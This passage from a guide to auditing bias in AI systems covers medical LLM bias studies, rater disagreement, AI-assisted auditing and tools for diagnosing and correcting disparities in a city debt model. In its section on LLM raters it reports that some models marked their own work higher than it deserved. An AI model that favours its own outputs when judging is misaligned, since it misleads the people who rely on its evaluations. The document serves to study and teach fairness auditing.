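The rubrics also came out of several rounds of work. A panel of nine experts, from fields such as law, housing, education and medicine, listed possible harms and criticised drafts, and five physicians tried a draft on sample questions. The result covers six kinds of bias. An answer may be:

- inaccurate for some groups
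- written as if some groups did not exist
- stereotyped
- silent about the social causes of a health gap
- too accepting of a biased question
- likely to deprive some people of care or information.

Raters used one version of the rubric for single answers, another for choosing the less biased of two answers to the same question, and a third for pairs of questions that differ in one detail. With the third, they first had to decide whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ. That decision requires medical knowledge, so a computer check for differences between answers is not enough. A patient's race should not change a kidney calculation, but a patient's location can change the most likely diagnosis, in which case identical answers might be a failure.

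### Where the raters disagreed

Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, 9 health-equity experts and 262 consumers. The health-equity experts came from fields such as social work and epidemiology, and five also had medical training. The consumers came from US survey panels and had no professional training in medicine or health equity. The table shows how often the two professional groups reported bias.

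| Material | Physicians | Health-equity experts |
|---|---|---|
| EquityMedQA questions | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| A mixture of ordinary medical questions and OMAQ | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Pairs from CC-Manual | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The equity experts and physicians often objected to different answers, though their overall results on EquityMedQA were similar. The equity experts found more inaccuracy and exclusion in answers to the EHAI questions, while the physicians found more bias in answers to ordinary health searches and to questions written by Med-PaLM 2. When comparing Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor on ordinary searches, the equity experts judged the newer model less biased in 19.3% of cases and the physicians in 2.9%.

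Consumers, who rated only the mixture, reported more bias than either professional group. Younger consumers reported more than older ones, and black consumers more than white ones. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and consumers for what they have experienced. Consumers may also have reported bias as a precaution when they couldn't judge the medical content. The study had no correct ratings to compare against, so it can't show which group was right.

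The raters did miss some clear errors. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that black and white patients have skin of different thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed. Most raters also raised no objection when the model recommended kidney equations with the race multiplier, which the US task force had already replaced. Fatigue may partly explain these misses, since one physician rated 3,006 items and the typical physician spent about a minute on each. But a rater who had learned the multiplier in medical school might have approved it even with much more time.

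Because of these misses, a team that counts an answer as biased only when most raters say so will drop the skin myth from its results. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at technology companies who had asked users to look for bias. Some of the practitioners worried that a majority vote could hide the bias. A single objection is better treated as a reason to look again, because the objector may be the only rater who knows the facts or belongs to the group in question.

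### When a model changes its own answer

A test that changes one detail of a case can mislead, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with clinical agents, which are language models that take a series of steps such as ordering tests and prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged. The main agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

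An auditor who finds that 10% of decisions change with the patient's race therefore needs to know how many would have changed anyway. Even then, a simple count of changes can miss a serious bias. Suppose an agent recommends a strong painkiller in 80% of runs when the patient is white and 70% when the same patient is black. The calculation goes like this:

- Two runs for the white patient differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).
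- Two runs for the black patient differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the average for the two patients is 37%.
- One run for each patient gives different decisions 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2).

A gap of ten percentage points in treatment has raised the rate of changes by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no decision, the increase over the average is the square of the gap, here 0.1 × 0.1. The direction of the changes is much more informative. Out of every 38 changes, 24 leave the black patient without the drug and 14 leave the white patient without it. A team should therefore count how often each group loses out as well as how often the decision changes.

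Some tests reduce the noise by repeating each question. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), the model answers each question five times before a change and five times after it, and a shift in the majority answer counts as possible bias. Repetition makes the result steadier, but comparing only majority answers would usually miss the difference in the painkiller example, where most runs favour treatment for both patients. It is safer to also record how many runs favour treatment for each patient.

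### Where clinical language models stand now

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies of medical language models found bias. One of the largest experiments gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

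In contrast, the newest large study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026), found no reliable difference in any of 1,386 comparisons after allowing for the number of tests. It tested 17 models, some of them in several settings, on six short acute-pain cases and 50 cases written by clinicians. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex and others gave only a name, because a model may have learned to avoid bias when a prompt contains the word "black" but not when it contains only a name. Each group had two or more names, since any one name may have associations of its own. Pain ratings were the same to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured black patients.

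The models differed greatly in how often they recommended the higher opioid dose. For the same white male patient, one configuration did so in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. This difference matters far more to a hospital choosing a model for pain care than any bias the study could detect.

But these results don't show that clinical language models in general are unbiased. Some of the opioid results were imprecise, and the first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. No clinician reviewed the six short cases. The models also had to reply in a fixed format, so raters had no prose to examine and would have missed, for example, a remark about a Hispanic patient's fear of addiction. Akhras and colleagues did have specialists examine prose, and the specialists reported bias in 33% of ratings of answers to 100 provocative questions and in 26% of ratings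 of 84 pairs. However, the model they tested dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models write.

Results also vary by task. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026) tested whether models kept their emergency triage decisions when a demographic detail changed. One version of the medical model MedGemma did so only 25% of the time, while another medical model, MedLLaMA2, did so 97% of the time. A hospital can't infer from the pain study that its own triage tool is fair. It has to test the exact model and settings it will use.

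Clinicians can make such tests more revealing by writing cases in which competent doctors might disagree. A broken thigh bone calls for strong pain relief whoever the patient is, so it is less likely to reveal bias. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used both clear-cut cases of anorexia, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in men, and ambiguous cases that several diagnoses could fit. If changing a patient's sex changes the diagnosis, the test shows that the model responded to sex, but it doesn't explain why.

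### What people without specialist training find

People affected by a system's decisions may notice problems that neither engineers nor professionals think of. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool that lets ordinary users check Perspective API, a program that rates how offensive online comments are. The user rates about 20 comments. IndieLabel uses these ratings to predict how the same person would rate a much larger collection, then shows where the predictions differ from Perspective API's ratings. The user then picks topics to investigate and writes a report for the developer. The process takes about half an hour.

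Seventeen people without technical training examined a program that flags comments and found the same kinds of problems that expert audits had already reported, along with new ones. The program flagged too many comments about race or sexual assault, including ones a survivor might write, and it flagged slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed. Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Developers can fix a word list quickly, but they have to choose a policy to settle that disagreement.

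Lay auditors did less well when they had to foresee harm from a description of a system. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to each assess up to three of 13 public-sector systems, used for tasks such as allocating housing or detecting immigration fraud. The researchers had listed the groups that each system might harm. Participants named at least one listed group in 81.5% of responses, but on average they named only about half. They usually thought of race and national origin where these were relevant, but named gender in only 50% of the relevant cases, age in 43% and parental status in 29%. People reviewing a housing system could therefore consider ethnic minorities carefully but overlook single parents.

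The researchers' list of groups was debatable. Participants also named veterans and married or unmarried people, which the researchers scored as mistakes because they had not listed them for any system. A housing officer might have agreed with the participants. The participants came from an online research panel and had passed a short quiz on AI bias, so they may have known more about AI bias than most residents, but less about these services than the people who use them. Jackson and colleagues also showed them a worked example by an invented social worker, which may have drawn their attention to some groups over others. A checklist of groups would probably help auditors miss fewer of them, as long as auditors can add to it.

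The largest of these studies used an automated search, then had a crowd judge which results mattered. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) turned activities from a US government time-use survey into everyday decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then made each decision in the role of 20 invented people from each group. The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They had searched for such cases, so the number doesn't show how common they are.

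The researchers saw patterns that no single case would have revealed. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as online booking in 40% of relevant decisions, compared with 57% for white, black and Asian characters. An assistant that always texts the plumber instead of requesting a written estimate leaves its user with less evidence in a later dispute, even though each choice looks harmless. A consumer adviser would recognise that problem, but a fairness test for hiring or lending would not cover it.

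The crowd, 500 US adults, made 8,010 comparisons to choose which cases most deserved a review. They prioritized cases with high stakes and cases in which every character from a group made the same choice. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political views. People who saw the same pair of cases agreed 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance, but their combined choices singled out some cases more clearly than chance would.

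Their explanations are a reason not to leave the decision to them, because a crowd can overlook a stereotype that its members believe. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door. One participant complained that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was just what a woman would do. Someone else considered a result wrong because male characters had called their children's carers more often than female ones, whereas the participant believed women are "more attentive to children's needs". Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall, even when every non-binary character behaved identically.

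These three studies suggest asking lay people and experts different things. Users can report what a system did to them or to people they know, and professionals can say whether an answer is true and what it leads to. The studies don't show that either group is better, because none gave both groups the same task. Neither kind of auditor is easy to recruit. The practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding users with the relevant background and guiding them without passing on the company's blind spots.

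### What AI assistance changes

A few dozen people can't try every question that a language model might receive, so auditors increasingly use other models to help. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom were new to auditing. The students spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant without help and 12 minutes with three AI tools. The order of the two sessions varied. One tool suggested questions, one pointed out possible failures in the replies, and one drafted the report.

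With the tools, the average share of probes that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better, six did worse, and 35 found nothing either way. The average number of different approaches per student also rose, from 2.5 to 3.3, although 33 of the 71 students tried no more than before. The group as a whole did not search more widely, because its members had together tried every type of approach and looked for every type of failure without the tools. So the tools mainly helped some individual auditors search more widely, which is most useful to a team with only two or three auditors.

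Some of the rise may not be real, because the students themselves decided whether a probe had succeeded, and with the tools they did so after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 probes as successes. In more than 200 exchanges, they entered the AI's failure label without counting the probe as successful, which looks more like going along with the AI than agreeing with it. With the tools, they also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

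The reports show the same habit, a form of automation bias. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. The drafts had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for the students' own reports, so a manager might well have taken them for more careful work. One student admitted spending little time thinking about what the AI had written. The AI's suggested questions had a milder effect. They gave ideas to people who were stuck, but six students said their own later questions had come to resemble the AI's.

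The participants were students working quickly in a classroom on a product they had no stake in. A pharmacist checking a medical AI assistant might challenge the tool's output more often, though one who is tired at the end of a shift might not. Park and colleagues recommend that independent experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help, which would show how much of the improvement was real.

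### Dividing the work between people and AI

Some teams also use a language model to do the rating. In medicine, these models can agree well with physicians, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that they need validation themselves, partly because they may favour their own answers. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 26 experts from the payments industry. On a ten-point scale, the models' marks for explanations of business risk averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Relative to the other models, two models marked their own work about 0.7 points too high and two about 0.3 points too low. Hiding the writer's name reduced these errors by about a quarter.

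That study was about payments, but a lenient judge could also miss subtle harm in a search for bias. *WHBench* (2026), a test of medical answers about women's health, reduces this risk with a checklist that experts write for each question. An answer fails unless it meets the checklist, and ordinary software adds up the score.

The evidence supports a division of labour along these lines:

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
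|---|---|---|
| Rerun questions, swap details and count changes | Software | The work is mechanical and needs many runs |
| Write scenarios | People first, then AI for variations | AI broadens the search, but its questions can be weaker and people start to copy them |
| Look for possible failures | People first, then AI as a second reader | People who see the AI's verdict first tend to adopt it |
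| Decide whether two people should get the same answer | People who know the field | The right answer may depend on the detail that changed |
| Decide how serious a failure is | Experts and affected people, separately | They know different consequences, and each group has its own stereotypes |
| Write the conclusion of a report | The person who signs it | Auditors seldom edit an AI draft |

Before a team relies on an AI judge to detect bias, it should have people rate a few hundred of the answers the judge rated, without seeing the judge's ratings. The sample should include some answers with faults that only a specialist would recognise. The team should measure what share of the biased answers the judge finds, as well as how often it agrees with people overall, because when few answers are biased, a judge that approves everything will still agree with people most of the time.

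### Turning a failure into a test

A failure recorded only in a report is easily lost. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retailers. The practitioners wanted to replay a conversation after a repair to see whether the problem had gone. They also wanted to check the auditing tools, since a tool might find fewer failures just because it had changed or stopped producing new tests.

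Suppose the city adds an assistant to its website that answers questions about debt. A counsellor notices that it tells a market trader to bring three months of payslips, which he doesn't have, and he gives up on his application. An analyst runs his question 20 times, and 14 answers ask for payslips without offering an alternative. The team then saves:

- his question, with the personal details removed, and a version from an employee
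- the exact version of the assistant, its settings and all 40 answers
- the rule for passing, which is that the answer must name a document a self-employed person is likely to have
- the name of the counsellor who wrote the rule and the reason for it
- a note of any part that an AI tool suggested or rated.

After a repair, the analyst runs both questions again and finds that one of the 20 answers to the trader still fails. The counsellor reads that answer before the city decides whether to release the new version. She also reads a few of the answers that passed, and finds one that tells the trader to bring his tax return but gives the address of an office that closed last year. The rule didn't cover addresses, so she writes another test.

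## Finding the cause of a disparity and correcting it

The city's model for predicting serious debt misses 40% of the self-employed households that need help, compared with 20% of employees' households. Several faults could produce this gap, and each needs a different correction, so the team has to find the cause before it changes the model.

The team should rule out chance first. The test data contained 200 self-employed households and 100 employees' households that were heading for serious debt. With samples of that size, the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 30 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The team should also be satisfied by now that the target is sound, because a bad target has to be replaced before anything else is fixed.

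### Five causes of the same gap

| Possible cause | Test for the data scientist | Question for the expert | Correction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train on growing shares of the group's records and see whether missed cases are still falling | Which self-employed people never appear in the records? | Collect more records or give existing ones more weight |
| Worse measurement | Compare a sample of records with a better source, such as bank statements | How does this figure get into the file, and when is it wrong? | Correct the records or use a more reliable variable |
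| Missing variable | Look for households with similar records but different outcomes, and see whether this group has more of them | What would you ask to tell these two households apart? | Add the information |
| Unsuitable threshold | Compare missed cases at the same false positive rate | How much worse is a missed household than an unwelcome visit? | Move the threshold |
| Real difference in prevalence | Compare the rate of debt in the records with an independent survey | Is debt really rarer in one group, or do staff just record it less often? | Keep the scores, and decide openly whether to change the threshold |

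The city can discount two of these causes using data it already has. If the threshold were too high for the self-employed, the model would also wrongly flag a smaller share of them, but its false positive rate is 5% in both groups. Since it finds a smaller share of the self-employed households in need at the same false positive rate, it must be worse at telling them apart from the rest. The difference in prevalence should have the opposite effect. Serious debt is twice as common among the self-employed (20% compared with 10%), and an accurate model tends to give higher scores to a group in which the problem is more common, so more of those in need should pass the threshold.

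In other systems, one group may have both a lower true positive rate and a lower false positive rate. The analyst can take people who scored about 30% and check what percentage of them in each group had the condition. If it was 30% in both groups, the scores are sound and the condition is probably rarer in the group with the lower rates. If it was 45% in that group, the model scores that group too low.

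The analyst tests whether the city has too few examples by training the model on a quarter, a half and all of the 6,000 self-employed households in the training data. The model misses 47% of those in need when trained on a quarter of them, 41% with half and 40% with all. Going from half to all lowers the miss rate by only one percentage point, so more records of the same kind would help little.

Worse measurement and a missing variable are harder to separate, because in both cases households that look alike in the data end up differently. The analyst prints 20 pairs, each matching a household the model missed with one that had nearly the same recorded facts but stayed out of debt. A debt counsellor reads a few and first asks which months the money came in. The file gives only yearly income, so a decorator who earned everything by September looks the same as a bookkeeper with a steady monthly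 income. The yearly figures are correct but omit this timing, which suggests a missing variable rather than worse measurement. The counsellor could be wrong that timing matters, so the analyst obtains monthly income for a sample of households and checks whether it distinguishes the missed households from their matches.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose the analyst never asks the counsellor and tries to close the gap by lowering the threshold for the self-employed. The table uses invented figures to compare this with the correction the counsellor suggested. Neither correction changes the flags for employees.

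| | Present model | Lower threshold for the self-employed | Monthly income added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, correctly flagged | 120 | 160 | 160 |
| Self-employed, flagged by mistake | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| All flags, including 125 for employees | 285 | 485 | 325 |
| Self-employed in need whom 285 visits reach | 120 (60%) | 94 (47%) | 140 (70%) |
| Employees in need whom 285 visits reach | 80 (80%) | 47 (47%) | 70 (70%) |

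Both corrections raise the model's true positive rate for the self-employed to 80%, the same as for employees, so they would look equally fair on a dashboard. But the city has staff for only 285 visits, and the lower threshold puts 485 households on the list. If staff work through the list in no particular order, they will visit 59% of those households and reach 47% of the households in need in each group. This closes the gap, but both groups get less help than before.

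Wrongly attributing the disparity to too few examples would also do harm, because the added records would repeat the flaws in the originals. Synthetic records of self-employed households would still be missing monthly income. If clerks had also recorded 80 households in debt as safe, copying the data until it was five times larger would leave 400 wrong labels.

### Correcting the reasons behind a prediction

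The counsellor worked from printed pairs of cases. Researchers have built software that gives experts more to examine and lets them act on what they find.

Some methods look for the cause in the training data. Pradhan (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, argues that measuring a model's bias, or explaining its predictions with existing methods, is not enough to locate the source. The paper introduces Gopher, a system that looks for describable subsets of the training data and estimates how much removing or changing each one would reduce the bias. Such a subset might be "self-employed households registered at the northern office". Someone who worked at that office would still have to say what was wrong with the records, and whether deleting them would remove the only evidence about people in that district.

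Other tools explain single predictions. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between one applicant's score and the model's average score among the facts in the applicant's file. A loan officer might see that a short employment history raised an applicant's risk score by eight points and a large deposit lowered it by five.

A model can make the right prediction for a bad reason. *FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a woman studying for a master's degree in biology who applies for a property loan. The model rejects her because she is a woman. A lending expert agrees with the rejection, since she has no job and too little capital, but objects to the model's reason. If the expert could only mark the decision as right or wrong, the fault would stay in the model.

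FairCaipi lets the expert correct the reason as well, in repeated rounds:

1. The software picks the unlabelled case with the most uncertain prediction.
2. The expert checks the prediction and corrects it if it is wrong.
3. If the prediction is right, the expert reads the explanation. It is biased if being a woman counted towards a bad rating or being a man counted towards a good one.
4. If it is biased, the software adds a copy of the case with the sex changed and the rating kept.
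5. The software retrains the model and shows how several fairness measures have changed, with a warning if they have worsened.

Heidrich and colleagues ran 100 rounds on a German credit dataset. They compared the result with an uncorrected model and with Reweighing, an established method that weights the training cases to give men and women equal chances of a good rating. The gaps below are in percentage points, and all disadvantage women.

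| | Uncorrected | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in good ratings overall | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gap in good ratings among creditworthy applicants | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Gap in good ratings among risky applicants | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

Reweighing worked as intended, but it more than doubled the gap between creditworthy men and women. FairCaipi narrowed all three gaps and was slightly more accurate.

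However, the experiment used a program in place of an expert. The program had access to the correct labels and followed a fixed rule for spotting biased explanations. It corrected explanations in only about 30 rounds and labels in about 35, and every round added a newly labelled case to the training data, so some of the gain may have come from better data. Heidrich and colleagues also expect the method to miss indirect bias. If an explanation includes a short employment history instead of sex, the rule doesn't flag it. A loan officer might suspect that maternity leave was the reason for the short history, but the experiment can't show how often real officers would notice.

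In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani and Slijepčević (2026) found that feedback on explanations also brought error rates for men and women closer together in image classification. Most of the methods they tested slightly reduced accuracy, but CAIPI, the method on which FairCaipi is based, showed signs of improving it.

Users can also change how much weight a model gives each fact. Taka and colleagues let lay people do this with loan decisions, then used the feedback to retrain one model for everybody and a separate model for each participant. Separate models show where people disagree, but a bank has to choose one set of rules for all its customers. In the second study, participants could see how their feedback affected the model's fairness as they worked. This was a sensible addition because it is hard to predict how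 changing one weight will affect each group.

### Editing a causal graph

Unlike a list of weights, a causal graph shows how one variable influences another. It might have an arrow from gender to working hours and another from working hours to income. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) lets users edit such a graph and then generates a new training dataset from it.

An algorithm draws the first version of the causal diagram by testing which variables remain related when others are held constant, and the user then corrects it. In a sample of 3,000 people from the 1994 US census, the algorithm drew an arrow from marital status to gender, and the user reversed it because marriage can't determine a person's sex. The software then listed every route from gender to income, and the user decided which arrows were unfair and deleted or weakened them.

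When a single variable *x* influences *y*, D-BIAS calculates the new value of *y* like this:

new *y* = constant + *αβx* + (1 − *α*)*βr*

Here *β* is the strength of the original arrow, *α* is the share of it that the user keeps, and *r* is a random value from a distribution similar to that of *x*. If the user weakens an arrow by 35%, *α* is 0.65. If the user deletes it, *α* is 0 and random values replace the influence of *x*. The software recalculates everything further along the arrows, then rescales the results to keep the overall distribution close to the original.

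In the census data, 31% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. Ghai and Mueller deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and working hours. The gap fell from 19 points to 6, while the accuracy of a model trained on the new data fell from 82% to 75%. Weakening two of the arrows instead of deleting them left a gap of 9 points.

In the new dataset, 21% of women have an income above $50,000, but the real incomes of the women in the census haven't changed. An employer might reasonably use these figures to train a model that suggests salaries without repeating past discrimination. But a lender who used them to judge what people can repay could approve loans that some women can't afford. So before editing the graph, the expert needs to know whether the model should describe the world as it is or help decide how to treat people.

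The graph can also be wrong in ways that look reasonable. In data on defendants scored by COMPAS, white people were older on average than black people, and the algorithm drew a causal arrow between age and race. Ghai and Mueller recognised this as an effect of who was in the sample. They also showed that a user could make bias worse by strengthening two arrows, which widened the gender gap in income from 19 points to 37. The software logs every change, so a reviewer can check who did what.

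Ten people tried D-BIAS, eight graduate students and two software engineers, and all completed the five set tasks. They trusted it more than an automatic tool and felt they understood it better, but found it harder to use. The automatic tool was a mock-up that Ghai and Mueller had set to match D-BIAS's best results. The comparison therefore measured how people felt about being in control and couldn't show whether their edits were any good. Most participants were computer scientists, so the study also provides little evidence of how a labour economist or payroll manager would use the graph.

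### A tool designed with loan officers

Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, started by consulting the people who would use their tool, FairHIL. They held two workshops with six loan officers from an Italian bank and two with six of its data scientists, and asked both groups to look for unfairness in 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications.

The data scientists mostly compared groups and asked for more fairness measures. The loan officers looked mainly at individuals, most often at whether each could afford the loan. One officer had worked in a small-town branch and thought that staff there knew things about customers that would never be in a model's data.

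Knowledge of the field could also make a disparity seem normal. One officer saw that the bank approved more applications from Italians than from foreigners and thought it unremarkable, because Italians usually earn more. Income may well be the cause, but an analyst should check whether the gap remains among applicants with the same income and outgoings.

FairHIL has seven parts, which let users choose or build a fairness measure, read a summary of the data, explore a causal graph, see approval rates for each value of a variable, combine variables to find smaller groups, open the original records, and compare similar applications. Nakao and colleagues simplified the set-up for loan officers and gave them one standard measure instead of five.

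They then asked eight loan officers and nine data scientists to think aloud while using the tool for up to an hour. Both groups rated it about equally useful. Six of the officers and all the data scientists said they would compare similar applications, and four officers wanted to build their own measure, mainly to capture affordability. But five officers struggled to understand what a target was, and four struggled with the term "sensitive feature", which several took to mean any fact that mattered to the decision. An officer who read it that way might mark income as sensitive but not citizenship.

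The researchers didn't measure whether anyone found a real problem, because they considered fairness too subjective to score. They also left correction out of the tool, although one loan officer had asked whether users could remove gender from the graph. So the study gives good guidance on what loan officers want to see, but doesn't establish that this information helps them diagnose bias better.

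Some of the officers' comments suggest they could misread the tool's output. One officer compared a rejected application with an approved one and thought the rejected applicant's request for much more money was probably one of the main reasons for the rejection. But two real applications usually differ in many ways, so to test this an analyst would have to change only the amount and run the model again. Another officer welcomed the graph as confirmation of a long-held belief that age mattered more than gender or citizenship. Tools that officers can use this way should also help them look for evidence against their beliefs.

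### When software chooses what to show

Automatic searches for bias can narrow what people look at. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people who build machine-learning models to review two invented systems for rating employees. One review tool listed the 12 results an algorithm had flagged as possible bias and hid the rest until the user clicked to see them. The other showed every result and highlighted the 12.

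With the list, participants chose an average of 0.56 unflagged results for further investigation, even though the researchers had told them how to open the hidden results. When they could see everything, they chose an average of 2.25. They chose some unflagged results for reasons the algorithm could not have considered. One participant, for example, thought wrongly rating someone as below standard could do particular harm.

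Nobody knew which results deserved attention, so the study can't show that the longer selections were better. The participants also weren't HR specialists, who might have been more willing to depart from the list. But hiding results didn't clearly save time, and participants were about evenly split on which tool they preferred. So it makes sense to show an expert reviewer all the results with the flagged ones highlighted, unless there are too many to read. The expert could also write down which groups she is worried about before seeing any flags.

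### Health workers who corrected synthetic records

*Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how well domain experts correct bias. It studies representation bias in a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from 17 facts about a patient. The researchers had 4,303 patient records and a program that could generate more. Such programs can produce records of impossible patients, such as someone with obesity and an underweight body mass index (BMI) of less than 18.

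The study measured balance with the representation rate, which is the number of records in a category divided by the number in the largest category of the same variable:

*r*ₐ = *a* / max(*a*, *b*, *c*)

If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild condition, 150 with a moderate one and 250 with a severe one, the rates relative to the largest category are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A separate coverage measure checks whether each category has a minimum number of records. If the minimum is 200, the moderate category fails.

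Thirty-five health workers took part online: 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 others, such as paramedics and medical researchers. They had up to 30 minutes to find underrepresented categories, generate synthetic patients, edit or delete implausible ones, and retrain the model. They could repeat the process, and the software displayed accuracy and data quality throughout.

Twenty-four participants raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and the other 11 left it unchanged. Thirty-one improved representation, raising the representation rate by about 4% and coverage by about 6% on average. Nobody made any of these measures worse, perhaps partly because participants could undo their changes.

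The researchers also ran an automated version, which searched for the settings that gave the best representation and coverage without anyone checking the records. It raised accuracy from the original model's 93% to 93.8%, so the 11 participants who made no improvement finished below it. Across all 35 participants, the average lead over the automated version was about 0.6%. Bhattacharya and colleagues report an average lead of 1.3%, but that figure seems to fit only the 24 who improved the model.

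Even that lead can't be credited to medical knowledge, because no lay people did the same task. The software highlighted the weakest categories and showed the model's confidence for each synthetic patient. Someone with no medical training could have followed these cues, deleted the oddest records and kept the version with the highest accuracy. Nobody edited the data in the automated version, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having anyone check the data.

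The best evidence that expertise mattered is which data participants edited. Those who raised accuracy made at least 28% more changes to diagnostic measurements than those who didn't, although the two groups made a similar number of changes overall. Physicians and people with more than five years' experience also improved representation most. But accuracy did not differ significantly by profession or experience, though one might expect it to if medical knowledge were behind the gain. With only 9 to 15 people in most of these groups, the study could have missed a difference. The researchers also did not check anyone's professional credentials themselves, relying instead on a recruitment platform and a screening questionnaire.

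Expert editing may also have introduced bias. The data quality score fell, mainly because variables became more strongly correlated. Some participants thought the stronger correlations made the data more realistic. One had looked for patients with a very low BMI and very high blood pressure, reasoning that thin people generally have low blood pressure. But some thin people do have high blood pressure, and models tend to miss such unusual patients, so editors should keep rare cases and remove only impossible ones.

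The results also don't show whether the model became fairer. A higher representation rate means that the dataset contains more records from a small category, and higher overall accuracy may come from patients who were already well represented. The headline results don't measure whether the model now misses fewer cases in the small categories, which is what matters to patients. Participants also pointed out that the categories don't all need to be the same size. The program was less reliable when someone asked for more synthetic patients than there were real ones to learn from, and some participants generated more than 50,000. If a category has only 30 real patients, the experts' time would probably be better used finding more real patients.

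### Checks after a correction

The city decides to add monthly income to its model. Before using the new version, the team recalculates every measure for every group, including the measures it wasn't trying to improve, because a correction can close one gap and widen another, as Reweighing did. The team also checks subgroups of the self-employed. People who started their business this year have few months of income to report, so the new variable may not help them much.

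The team then checks who loses out from the improvement. With 285 visits, the city would reach 20 more self-employed households in need than before but 10 fewer employees' households. It could avoid that loss by paying for 40 more visits. If it can't, the head of the debt service has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, because she can't settle that with a fairness measure.

Next, the counsellors read 30 cases in which the old and new models disagree, without knowing which model flagged which household. They agree with most of the new flags, but two are for retired couples who do a little consulting and live on their savings, so months without earnings don't indicate financial trouble. The analyst adds savings to the model and repeats the earlier checks.

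The last test needs households that the team has not used at any stage, preferably from a later year. The more versions a team tries, as lenders do when they look for a less discriminatory alternative, the more likely it is that the best one did well on the old test data by chance. The new sample also has to be large enough. With 200 self-employed households and 100 employees' households in need, the true gap could still be almost ten percentage points, the most the city has said it will accept, even if the measured gap is zero. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many households, so the city plans to combine the results of several years and continue the counsellors' case reviews in the meantime.

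## Auditing a system against a law or standard

So far the city's team has set its own limits and checked its own corrections. An audit lets someone else judge the result by comparing the system with stated criteria and documenting the comparison. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a policy the organisation has adopted.

### The steps of an audit

| Step | What the auditor does | What a domain expert adds |
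|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides which system, version, period and decisions to examine | Points out where staff depart from the official process |
| Criteria | Turns the law or standard into questions with checkable answers | Says what the system ought to measure, and which groups or types of case to separate |
| Access | Obtains data, documents, interviews and, if possible, the model | Knows what other records exist, such as complaints |
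| Evidence | Recalculates results, reads cases and watches staff at work | Judges whether a record means what it appears to mean |
| Findings | States where the system falls short of each criterion, and how certain this is | Explains the likely cause and who bears the consequences |
| Response | Records what the owner will change and by when, then checks it | Judges whether the change would work in practice |

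An auditor who sets the scope too narrowly can miss the problem even if the rest of the audit is done well. Suppose the city asks for an audit of its debt model and the auditor tests only the scores, while a team leader has been taking one housing estate off the visit list because staff dislike going there. The scores wouldn't show this, but a social worker would mention it in the first interview.

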